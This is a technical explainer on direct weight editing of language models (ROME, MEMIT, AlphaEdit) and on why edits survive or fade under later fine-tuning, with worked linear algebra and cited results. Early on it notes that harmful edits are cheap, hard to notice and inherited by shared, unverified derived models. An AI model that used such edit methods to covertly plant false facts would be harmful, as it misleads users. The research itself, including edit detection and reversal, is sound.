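# Why some weight edits survive later gradient updates and others are overwritten

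## Weight edits, later training and the linear algebra needed

A weight edit is a direct change to the weights of a trained language model, meant to alter one fact or behaviour and little else. Editing methods usually compute the change with a formula, so correcting a wrong or outdated fact this way takes far less computation than retraining. Developers usually fine-tune an edited model afterwards, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job, and this changes the weights again. Some edits survive this later training and others disappear.

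Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, followed one edit through this sequence. Before the edit, their model's most probable completion of "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" was "Microsoft", with a probability of 0.258. They used the editing method ROME to change the answer to "Apple", whose probability rose to 0.992. They then fine-tuned the model on general text unrelated to the edited fact, having removed every passage that contained a content word from the prompt or the true answer. The probability of "Apple" fell to 0.297 after 0.4 of a pass through the data and to 0.049 after 1.2 passes, and by 1.6 passes "Apple" had left the top three. The most probable answer was then "Intel", at about 0.25, rather than the original "Microsoft".

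If fine-tuning destroys corrections, developers must repeat them in every model they derive from the corrected one. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that if edits persist, the derived models inherit harmful edits too. This is a practical worry because editing takes few resources and is hard to notice, and because people can upload and download altered models without any verification. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe this lack of verification at length in *Position*.

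Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more under later training than those of another method, MEMIT. This is surprising because AlphaEdit, the best known of a family of similar methods, confines an edit to parts of a layer that ordinary text hardly uses, so later training on ordinary text should leave the edit alone. MEMIT has no such restriction. Understanding this reasoning in detail requires knowing what an edit changes and a small amount of linear algebra.

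### An MLP layer as a map from keys to values

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer adds two contributions to that vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called the MLP, or feed-forward network, works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. The vector that enters W is the key, k, and the vector that comes out is the value, v = Wk. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.) In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, W turns a key of 16,384 numbers into a value of 4,096 numbers.

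*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, gave the main evidence for treating W as a store of facts. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the words naming the subject, so that the model tended to lose the answer. They then restored internal activations one at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring an MLP contribution in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the key at this token identifies the subject, that the value carries the subject's properties, and that attention in higher layers copies those properties to where the model produces its answer.

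On this view W is a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which a single matrix stores many pairs of keys and values if Wk is close to v for each pair. Editing a fact requires its key k* and a new value v*. Meng and colleagues obtained k* by averaging the subject's key over a set of short random contexts. They found v* by searching for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer when substituted for the layer's real output. Because k* is an average, the key that arises in a given sentence only approximates it even before any later training, which affects the edit's survival.

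The key-value description predates ROME, but the words originally had a different meaning. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues used "key" for a row of the MLP's first matrix, which acts as a pattern detector, and "value" for the matching vector in the second matrix. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as fragments ending in a range of times. Editing research mostly follows Meng's usage, where the key is the whole vector entering W. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still describes MEMIT in these terms, as a method that writes many associations at once across a range of layers.

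### An edit in two dimensions

Take a toy layer whose keys and values have two numbers each, and let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The fact to change has the key k* = (1, 1), so the layer now produces Wk* = (2, 1). Suppose the new answer needs v* = (2, 4). The difference between the desired value and the present one is the residual, r = v* - Wk* = (0, 3). An edit has to add r whenever k* comes in, and it can do so with one more vector, q:

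(W + r qᵀ) k = Wk + r (q·k)

Here q·k is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The layer produces exactly v* for the edited fact if q·k* = 1, and the edit has no effect for any key with q·k = 0. We can call q the "read vector" because it determines which inputs the edit responds to, although the literature has no standard term for it.

The matrix r qᵀ is the outer product of r and q, so its entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of r times the j-th entry of q. With q = (0, 1), it has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), and the edited matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 4). The edited matrix takes (1, 1) to (2, 4), as intended, and still takes (1, 0) to (2, 0). The choice q = (½, ½) also gives q·k* = 1 and installs the same fact, but the edited matrix would then take (1, 0) to (2, 1.5). Many read vectors can therefore install the same fact, but they change the outputs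 for other keys differently. ROME and MEMIT choose theirs to keep the average change on ordinary text small, while AlphaEdit restricts the choice to little-used directions.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Every output of r qᵀ is a multiple of r, so r qᵀ has rank one. A "rank-one edit" is an edit of this form. A batch of edits to one layer adds several outer products, and the rank of the sum is at most the number of facts edited.

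The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

M = σ₁ a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂ a₂b₂ᵀ + …

The vectors a (left singular vectors) have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The same is true of the vectors b (right singular vectors). The singular values σ are the strengths of the pieces, in descending order. The edit changes the toy layer's singular values from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2. After the edit, the strongest piece lies along the direction that the edit enlarged.

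A matrix norm measures a matrix's overall size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for the edited toy matrix is √20, or about 4.47. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 4, and is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For a rank-one edit, both norms equal the length of r times the length of q, which is 3 in the example.

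### Which directions ordinary text uses

Suppose the toy layer receives only two keys from ordinary text, (2, 0.05) and (2, -0.05), equally often. The second-moment matrix C is the average of k kᵀ over the keys, which here has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0.0025). An eigenvector of C is a direction that C only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which for C equals the average squared size of the keys along that direction. Here the eigenvectors lie along the two coordinate axes, with eigenvalues 4 and 0.0025, so keys from ordinary text are large along the first axis and close to zero along the second. Meng and colleagues estimated C for real layers from a sample of Wikipedia text. They wrote it as the sum KKᵀ, with the keys as the columns of K, which differs from the average only by a constant factor.

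The null space of a set of keys contains all directions perpendicular to every key. If both toy keys were exactly (2, 0), their null space would be the whole second axis, and an edit with its read vector on that axis would not change their values. For real keys, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, estimated the keys of preserved knowledge from 100,000 facts and noted that the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. They removed the directions with eigenvalues above 0.01 and kept the rest, so their "null space" can include directions that the keys use slightly.

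A projection keeps the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace (a line, a plane or their higher-dimensional equivalent) and discards the rest. The matrix P that projects onto the second axis has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It takes (1, 1) to (0, 1), and applying it again changes nothing. AlphaEdit multiplies its update by a projection matrix that removes any response the update would have to the preserved keys.

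The angle between a vector k and a subspace measures how much of k remains after projection onto the subspace. The cosine of the angle is the length of Pk divided by the length of k. The key (1, 1) makes an angle of 45 degrees with the second axis. The key (1, 0.1) makes an angle of about 84 degrees, so an edit restricted to that axis needs a read vector q = (0, 10), ten times as long as the earlier one, to reach q·k = 1. Principal angles extend the idea to two subspaces. For example, two planes that meet in a line have a principal angle of zero along the line and a second one equal to the tilt between them.

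### What later training does to the weights

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For the matrix W and a single token, the plain step adds -η g kᵀ, where η is the step size, k is the token's key and g describes how the loss changes with the layer's output. Each step is thus an outer product with a training key on its input side. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this fact to write a linear layer trained with such steps as a function of its training examples. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the entries of the step, so their steps don't have exactly this outer-product form.

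Full fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and applies such steps to all of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and trains a small addition BA, whose rank may be as low as one or two. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first, and BA can be merged into W₀ after training. *DoRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits each column of the matrix into a length and a direction, trains the length freely and applies LoRA to the direction. Changing a column's length also rescales any part of an earlier edit in that column.

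Whether an edit survives also depends on which matrices the later training updates. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLPs. Training this way leaves a ROME edit unchanged, because ROME edits an MLP matrix, but it can still change the keys that reach that matrix.

### Three meanings of survival

After later training, the edited matrix is W + r qᵀ + D, where D is the sum of all later changes to it. The fact's key has also changed, to k', because earlier layers have changed. Survival can refer to the weights, the layer's output or the model's answer, and an edit can survive in one of these senses but not another.

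The edit remains in the weights unless D contains something close to -r qᵀ, which would cancel it. One can sometimes detect an edit from the weights alone. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ROME's edit matrix with the SVD component of the edited matrix that has the largest singular value. In GPT-2 XL the two were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and removing that component restored the model's original output in 87% of cases. In Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20 and the same removal worked in 5% of cases, though removing the top fifteen components raised this to 80%. The models were not fine-tuned after editing, so these results don't show how long an edit remains detectable.

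The layer's output depends on the key as well. An intact edit contributes r (q·k'), and the retained strength s is the share of the intended change that the layer still produces, so s = q·k'. In the toy example, if later training moves the key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), the edit with q = (0, 1) adds (0, 1.5) instead of (0, 3). The edit loses half of its effect even though the edit matrix is unchanged. Such a change in a fact's key is called key drift.

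The model's answer also depends on everything after the edited layer. Cheng and colleagues made 100 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit and then fine-tuned only the unedited layers. The edited matrices did not change, but the edit success rate fell from 96% to 72%. Changed keys or changes in later layers could explain the fall, and the experiment did not separate the two.

An edit can fail at this last stage without any later training. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited models to name a new US president, then put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt, and the old answer returned. In such cases, they found that the added text weakened the new answer in the earlier layers but left it ranked above the old one at the subject's last token. Attention in later layers then brought the old answer back.

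Even a claim that the model still gives the new answer needs to specify the test, because different tests can give different results. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a model twenty invented facts one after another, using training rather than an editing formula. In 54 cases where a fact had been taught by repeating one statement, the final model failed every question about the fact, yet a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability remained. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that after an update by continued fine-tuning, a model can produce the new answer when asked but still accept both the old and the new one as correct when asked to verify them.

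Standard benchmarks also differ in what they count as a successful edit. As Cheng and colleagues explain, CounterFact, a set of false statements for testing edits, requires only that the new answer be more probable than the original one, while the question-answering set zsRE requires the model to generate the new answer. For the Windows Mobile edit, the model's top three answers after 1.2 passes were "Intel", "Nokia" and "Apple", in that order. The edit was still a success by CounterFact's rule because "Apple" ranked above "Microsoft", although the most likely answer was "Intel".

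## How rank-one edits and projection edits are computed

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) describes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as two-step procedures. Gradient descent first finds the desired value v* without changing any weights. A least-squares formula then changes W so that the fact's key k* produces v* or a value close to it. The three methods carry out the first step, which determines the residual r, in much the same way. They differ in the second step, which determines the read vector q.

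The search for v* usually continues past the point where the new answer becomes the most probable. Gupta and colleagues found that an unedited Llama 3 8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned. After editing, the new facts averaged 0.77 with MEMIT, 0.75 with AlphaEdit and 0.99 with EMMET, a version of ROME that edits facts in batches. Stopping the search as soon as the new answer became the most probable lowered these averages to between 0.33 and 0.61.

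### ROME

Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text and the columns of V the values that belong to them. ROME chooses the new matrix Ŵ that solves

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The constraint installs the new fact, and the quantity to minimise is the total error on everything else. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. They then add a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, for the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives

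ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Write C for KKᵀ and Δ for the change Ŵ − W. Subtracting the old equation from the new one leaves ΔC = Λ(k*)ᵀ, and since C is symmetric, Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The constraint requires Δk* = r, which fixes Λ as r divided by the number k*·C⁻¹k*. The result is

Δ = r qᵀ, with q = C⁻¹k* / (k*·C⁻¹k*)

Multiplying C by a constant leaves q unchanged, so C can be either a sum over keys or an average. The result also does not depend on the doubtful assumption that training solved a least-squares problem. Gupta and colleagues write the objective to preserve the layer's current outputs, whatever they are, so V equals WK by definition and the same formula follows.

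The formula has rank one because every row of Δ solves the same problem. Row i must output the i-th entry of r for k* and as little as possible for ordinary keys. All the rows are therefore multiples of one vector, the q with q·k* = 1 that minimises the average of (q·k)² over ordinary text. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the rows differently, penalising each weight separately according to how strongly the model's loss depends on it. Each row then has its own read vector, so even a one-fact edit generally has a higher rank.

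The read vector also determines how much of an edit reaches a key other than k*. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B and calculated q·k for the key of the same fact in another language. For German, q·k peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, and for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. The calculation is the same as for the retained strength s, except that translation rather than later training has changed the key.

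ROME requires C to be invertible, which takes about as many sampled keys as a key has entries. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used far more. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reports that the original calculation for GPT-2 XL used 44 million tokens, but it also reports that editing performance suffered when the sample was cut to the theoretical minimum.

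### MEMIT

ROME installs one fact at a time and works badly when repeated many times. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J. After all the edits, 21.0% were successful with ROME, compared with 96.7% with MEMIT, which installed them together.

MEMIT replaces the constraint with a second sum of squared errors, so new facts compete with old ones instead of taking absolute priority. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between the two objectives. Let K₁ hold the new keys as columns and R their residuals, and let C₀ be KKᵀ for the old keys. Setting the derivative of the combined error to zero, and again subtracting the equation that W already satisfies, gives

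Δ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, so Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This is a sum of outer products, one for each fact, and each fact's read vector now depends on the other keys in the batch. Nobody can list all the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues set C₀ = λC, where C is the average of k kᵀ over a text sample and λ is a weight, typically 15,000. With a larger λ, the edit preserves old knowledge better but fits the new facts less closely.

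For a single fact the formula simplifies to

Δ = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (λ + k*·C⁻¹k*)

MEMIT's read vector therefore points the same way as ROME's but is shorter, and the layer delivers only a share a / (λ + a) of the residual, where a = k*·C⁻¹k*. The average of k·C⁻¹k over the sampled keys always equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. With λ = 15,000, the layer would deliver about 52% of the residual for a key whose a equals this average, and more for a key that is unusual in ordinary text.

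Spreading the edit over several layers makes up much of the shortfall. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should have at the subject's last token. The edit to layer 3 is meant to supply a sixth of the missing difference, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, until the edit to layer 8 is meant to supply everything that remains. After editing each layer, MEMIT reruns the model to recompute the keys and the remaining difference, because an edit in one layer changes the input to all later layers. A MEMIT fact consists of six residuals and six read vectors, and the key at layer 8 is correct only if the edits below it are in place.

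### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty for disturbing old keys with a projection. Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, where K₀ holds the preserved keys, and keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01. These become the columns of a matrix Û, and the projection is P = ÛÛᵀ. They use K₀K₀ᵀ instead of K₀ because it has only as many rows and columns as a key has entries. For any vector x, x·K₀K₀ᵀx is the squared length of K₀ᵀx, so K₀K₀ᵀ and K₀ᵀ have the same null space.

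If P projects onto a true null space, then PK₀ = 0, and an update of the form ΔP leaves the value of every preserved key as it was. AlphaEdit then minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where V₁ holds the new values and Kₚ the keys of facts edited earlier. The first term fits the new facts. The second, a ridge term, keeps the update small, and the third protects earlier edits. The solution is

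ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. MEMIT's formula for a sequence of edits has K₀K₀ᵀ where AlphaEdit has I, and it lacks P.

The term for earlier edits matters a great deal in long sequences of edits. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that when 2,000 edits were made to Llama 3 8B one at a time, 95.6% succeeded with such a term and none succeeded without it.

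Now take one new fact and no earlier ones, and give the ridge term a weight λ (in the formula above, λ = 1). This λ is separate from MEMIT's. An update that has already gone through P responds to k* exactly as it responds to Pk*. Each row is then an ordinary ridge regression with a single data point, and the solution is

Δ = r qᵀ, with q = Pk* / (λ + ‖Pk*‖²)

A one-fact AlphaEdit edit also has rank one. Both methods start from k* and reweight its components along the eigenvectors of C. ROME divides each component by the corresponding eigenvalue, so heavily used directions get less weight. AlphaEdit multiplies each component by 0 or 1, which removes some components and leaves the rest unchanged.

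Papers give different formulas for these updates, so comparing papers requires checking which formula each one uses. Verma and colleagues write AlphaEdit as MEMIT's update multiplied by P, a form that still divides by the eigenvalues within the kept directions. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives ROME's update in its background section as r(k*)ᵀ / ‖k*‖², without C. This formula also installs the fact, but it does not account for how ordinary text uses the layer.

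### How large an edit has to be

Suppose an edit hits its target exactly, so q·k* = 1. The dot product equals ‖q‖ ‖k*‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between q and k*. The norm of a rank-one edit is ‖r‖ ‖q‖, which gives

‖Δ‖ = ‖r‖ / (‖k*‖ cos φ)

The edit is smallest when φ = 0, meaning q points along k*. Favoring quiet directions turns q away from k* and makes the edit larger. For an exact projection edit, ‖k*‖ cos φ equals ‖Pk*‖, the length of the key after projection. If a fact's key lies almost entirely in busy directions, this length is small and the edit must be very large.

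The length of the residual also varies between datasets. *AlphaEdit+* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 88.5 for CounterFact and 21.6 for zsRE. At the same angle and key length, a typical CounterFact edit would therefore be about four times as large as a typical zsRE edit.

To compare the methods in three dimensions, let C be diagonal with entries 100, 1 and 0.01, and let k* = (3, 1, 0.2). Keys from ordinary text then have large components along the first direction and very small ones along the third. For ROME, C⁻¹k* = (0.03, 1, 20) and k*·C⁻¹k* = 5.09, so q ≈ (0.006, 0.196, 3.93). A projection edit that keeps only the third axis has Pk* = (0, 0, 0.2) and, with no ridge term, q = (0, 0, 5). For the minimum-norm edit, ‖k*‖² = 10.04, so q = k* / 10.04.

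| Edit | Read vector q | Length of q | Angle φ | Average of (q·k)² on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm | (0.299, 0.100, 0.020) | 0.32 | 0° | 8.94 |
| ROME | (0.006, 0.196, 3.93) | 3.93 | 85.4° | 0.196 |
| Projection onto third axis | (0, 0, 5) | 5.00 | 86.4° | 0.250 |

All three edits produce exactly v* for k*. The minimum-norm edit is less than a twelfth the size of ROME's, but it disturbs ordinary text about 45 times as much. ROME's edit and the projection edit are similar. Both depend almost entirely on the third direction, where k* has a component of only 0.2, so any later change in that component has a large effect on both edits.

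The projection edit disturbs ordinary text slightly more than ROME does. This must happen whenever ordinary text has any component along the kept directions, because ROME minimises this disturbance among all edits that hit the target. The two methods converge as the third eigenvalue approaches zero. If it were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, ROME's read vector would be about (0.0001, 0.002, 4.99).

With AlphaEdit's ridge term set to λ = 1, the read vector in the example shrinks from (0, 0, 5) to about (0, 0, 0.19), and the edit delivers less than 4% of the intended change. With λ = 0.04, it would deliver half. The example's scale is arbitrary, so these percentages do not apply to real layers, but the mechanism does. *AlphaEdit+* proves that a share λ / (λ + ‖Pk*‖²) of the residual remains uncorrected. Its experiments agree with the direction of this result. AlphaEdit's editing scores were on average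 11.8% lower for facts whose keys closely resembled a preserved key than for facts whose keys only moderately resembled one.

The ridge term also limits the size of an edit. A one-fact read vector has length ‖Pk*‖ / (λ + ‖Pk*‖²), which is at most 1 / (2√λ) for any key. This limit is 0.5 when λ = 1 and about 0.16 when λ = 10, the value *BetaEdit* adopts from AlphaEdit's settings. ROME has no such limit. It divides by the eigenvalues, which can make q very long if k* has even a small component along a direction that the text sample hardly uses.

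This helps explain a measurement that seems to contradict the norm formula. When Gupta and colleagues applied 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original values with MEMIT but only doubled with AlphaEdit. These totals also depend on how successive edits add up, so they do not measure the size of a single edit. But they show that we cannot assume AlphaEdit's edits are larger in practice just because exact projection edits would be.

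### How empty the null space is in real models

Preserved knowledge is guaranteed to stay intact only if PK₀ = 0. This condition does not hold exactly in real models. Liu and colleagues point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. The result therefore depends on the eigenvalue cutoff used to construct P.

In Llama 3 8B, whose keys have 14,336 entries, Yang and colleagues found that only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above AlphaEdit's default threshold, so the projection P was almost the identity matrix. Switching the projection off barely changed edit success, success on paraphrased prompts or the preservation of related facts. Raising the ridge weight from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved all three. Lowering the threshold so that P removed more directions preserved related facts better but sharply reduced edit success.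 CrispEdit also uses a hard cutoff, but bases it on the curvature of the loss.

These findings weaken the contrast between the two families of methods. With a projection close to the identity, a one-fact AlphaEdit edit is nearly the minimum-norm edit with a ridge term, except along the few dozen busiest directions. Those few directions can still matter if they hold much of the key. In the three-dimensional example, the first direction holds 90% of the squared length of k*. Removing only that direction, with no ridge term, gives q ≈ (0, 0.96, 0.19). This vector is about three times as long as the minimum-norm one and a quarter as long as ROME's, and it disturbs ordinary text about a tenth as much as the minimum-norm one. How far a real AlphaEdit edit lies from k* therefore depends on how much of each key lies along the few dozen removed directions, which can't be determined from the number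 of directions alone.

*BetaEdit* directly measures leakage, the damage to preserved knowledge, as the Frobenius norm of (W + Δ)K₀ − V₀, which would be zero if the guarantee held. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero, kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. The small example shows how a hard cut can cause this by leaving all the kept directions unprotected, no matter how much their eigenvalues differ.

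Liu and colleagues' remedy is to put the penalty on K₀ back into AlphaEdit's objective, so that the method combines the hard cut with soft down-weighting. They tested it by removing that penalty from their own method and making 5,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable of all:

| Model | Edit success with the penalty | Edit success without it |
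|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 0% |
| GPT-J | 96.6% | 95.9% |

Without the penalty, leakage in Llama 3 and Qwen3 damaged much more than the edits. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was about 60% with the penalty and 10% without it. The penalty made little difference in GPT-J, so the harm from leakage evidently varies greatly between models.

Suresh and Hariharan repeated AlphaEdit's original experiments and then continued to 10,000 edits. They used the original code, with batches of 100 CounterFact edits and the benchmark's usual rule for success.

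| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The results at 2,000 edits match those of Fang and colleagues, but even at that point preservation was incomplete. The share of prompts about related subjects for which the model still preferred the correct answer fell from 89.5% to 69.0% in Llama 3 8B and from 83.4% to 75.7% in GPT-J.

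The results at 5,000 edits are harder to interpret. A damaged model would score near 50% by chance, because the rule compares only two answers. But it would be strange for a damaged GPT-J to recover to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. *BetaEdit* reports 95.9% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J at 5,000 edits under a stricter rule, so the dip looks more like a fault in that run than a limit of the method. The figure for Llama 3 8B at 10,000 edits is better supported, since Gupta and colleagues obtained 72.7% with the same batch size.

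AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models long before 5,000 edits. After 2,000 edits the success rate was 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B and 48.9% on Phi-3, although Phi-3 had scored 46.4% before any editing, so its result is weak evidence about the method. For Gemma 2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step that rescales the MLP's output. The formulas above determine what W produces, but in such a model that output passes through a further nonlinear step before it reaches the rest of the network.

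## Working out what a later update does to an edit

The editing formulas determine what a layer produces for a fact immediately after the edit. Later training can change this output by changing either the matrix or the key that reaches it.

### Three sources of change

Let F be the total change that later training makes to the edited matrix (D in the earlier discussion of survival), and suppose training also moves the fact's key from k* to k'. The layer produced (W + Δ)k* after the edit and now produces (W + Δ + F)k'. Subtracting one from the other gives

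(W + Δ + F)k' − (W + Δ)k* = Fk' + W(k' − k*) + Δ(k' − k*)

The equation is exact, however large the changes are. The term Fk' is direct overwriting, the effect of the new weights on the fact's current key. W(k' − k*) is shared drift, the original matrix's response to the change in the key. This drift also affects unedited facts. Δ(k' − k*) is edit-specific drift, which arises because the key is no longer the one the edit was built for.

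In the two-dimensional toy layer, W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), r = (0, 3), q = (0, 1) and k* = (1, 1). Suppose later training moves the key to (1, 0.5) and adds a matrix F with rows (0.2, 0) and (−0.4, 0). Direct overwriting is (0.2, −0.4), shared drift is (0, −0.5) and edit-specific drift is (0, −1.5). Their sum, (0.2, −2.4), changes the output from (2, 4) to (2.2, 1.6).

Wu (2026) published a two-term version of this equation in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*. Its terms are the weight change at the old keys and the key change passed through the new weights. Wu also noted that AlphaEdit's projection controls only the weight change, not key drift. The equation above counts the product F(k' − k*) as direct overwriting rather than key drift. The split of the remaining drift between W and Δ is derived here.

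Comparing edited facts with unedited ones gives a rough idea of how much edit-specific drift matters. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that models kept about 80% of their pretrained facts through several kinds of fine-tuning, whether or not they had been edited first, but kept a smaller share of ROME and MEMIT edits. Overwriting and shared drift affect both kinds of fact, so edit-specific drift could explain the gap. Another possible explanation is that pretraining stores a fact in many places, whereas ROME writes it into a single matrix.

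### Direct overwriting

Recall that a plain gradient step on one token adds −η g kᵀ, where g is the error vector. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, prove that the gradient for a whole sequence is the sum of such products, one per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens. With a constant step size, the total over a training run is

F = −η Σ gₜ kₜᵀ, so Fk' = −η Σ gₜ (kₜ·k')

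The sum covers every token in every step, and each kₜ is the key the model produced at that step. F therefore acts only on the span of the training keys, which is the set of vectors made by scaling and adding them. If k' is perpendicular to every training key, direct overwriting is zero. The loss does not penalize changes in such a direction, but it also provides no gradient there. Adam and LoRA depart from this form, as a later section explains.

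Saha, Garg and Roy used the same fact to stop image classifiers from forgetting earlier tasks in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021). After each task, they stored the main directions of every layer's inputs. When training on later tasks, they removed the part of each gradient that acted on those directions.

Let θ be the angle between k' and the span of the training keys. F ignores the part of k' outside the span, which gives

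‖Fk'‖ ≤ ‖F‖ ‖k'‖ cos θ

where ‖F‖ is the spectral norm. The outer-product form is published, and the bound follows from it in one step. In the toy layer, F could come from one training token with the key (1, 0). Then ‖F‖ = 0.447, ‖k'‖ = 1.118 and cos θ = 0.894, so the bound is 0.447, which is exactly the length of (0.2, −0.4).

The angle becomes uninformative in a long training run. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 entries, so a few tens of thousands of varied tokens can span the whole space and make cos θ equal to 1. A graded measure of overlap is then more useful. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum over N tokens gives

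‖Fk'‖ ≤ η √(Σ‖gₜ‖²) √(N k'·Cₜk')

where Cₜ is the second-moment matrix of the training keys. This bound is also derived here. It depends on how strongly the training data uses the directions that make up k', and on how large the errors are.

Neither bound contains r or q. For a given F and k', direct overwriting is the same whether ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit made the edit. Restricting q to quiet directions does not reduce direct overwriting, because F acts on the whole key, including its components along the busy directions. In the three-dimensional example, k* = (3, 1, 0.2) and C has diagonal entries 100, 1 and 0.01. If the training keys follow the same distribution, k*·Ck* is about 901, and the busiest direction contributes 900 of that.

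The restriction protects the edit matrix because training keys have small components along q, so F contains little that could cancel r qᵀ. A projection edit can therefore remain almost unchanged in the weights while other changes outweigh its effect on the layer's output.

The editing method can also affect F, because the error vectors depend on the model's predictions, which the edit has changed. An edit to several layers also changes the keys in the later ones. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers can apply the same F to each edited model instead of fine-tuning each one separately.

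#### Later edits as a form of later training

If the later change is another ROME edit, F is known exactly. An edit with residual r₂ and read vector q₂ adds r₂(q₂·k*) to the first fact's output. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this for a sequence of edits in *Knowledge in Superposition*. They found that the interference with an earlier edit is the sum of the later edits' residuals, each multiplied by the dot product of that later edit's read vector and the earlier edit's key.

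Hu and colleagues calculated the dot products for pairs among 128 CounterFact subjects in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most were close to zero, especially in larger models, but some were very large. In the first layer of GPT-J, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had a dot product of 1.00, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00. ROME edits middle layers, where these extreme cases may not occur, but Hu and colleagues found some overlap in every layer they examined.

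#### How much overwriting an edit can absorb

How much Fk' affects an edit depends on the length of Fk' relative to that of r. Residuals are typically about four times as long for CounterFact as for zsRE, so an Fk' of the same length would affect a typical zsRE edit far more. Cheng and colleagues found that zsRE edits generally faded more, but they attribute this to zsRE's stricter test.

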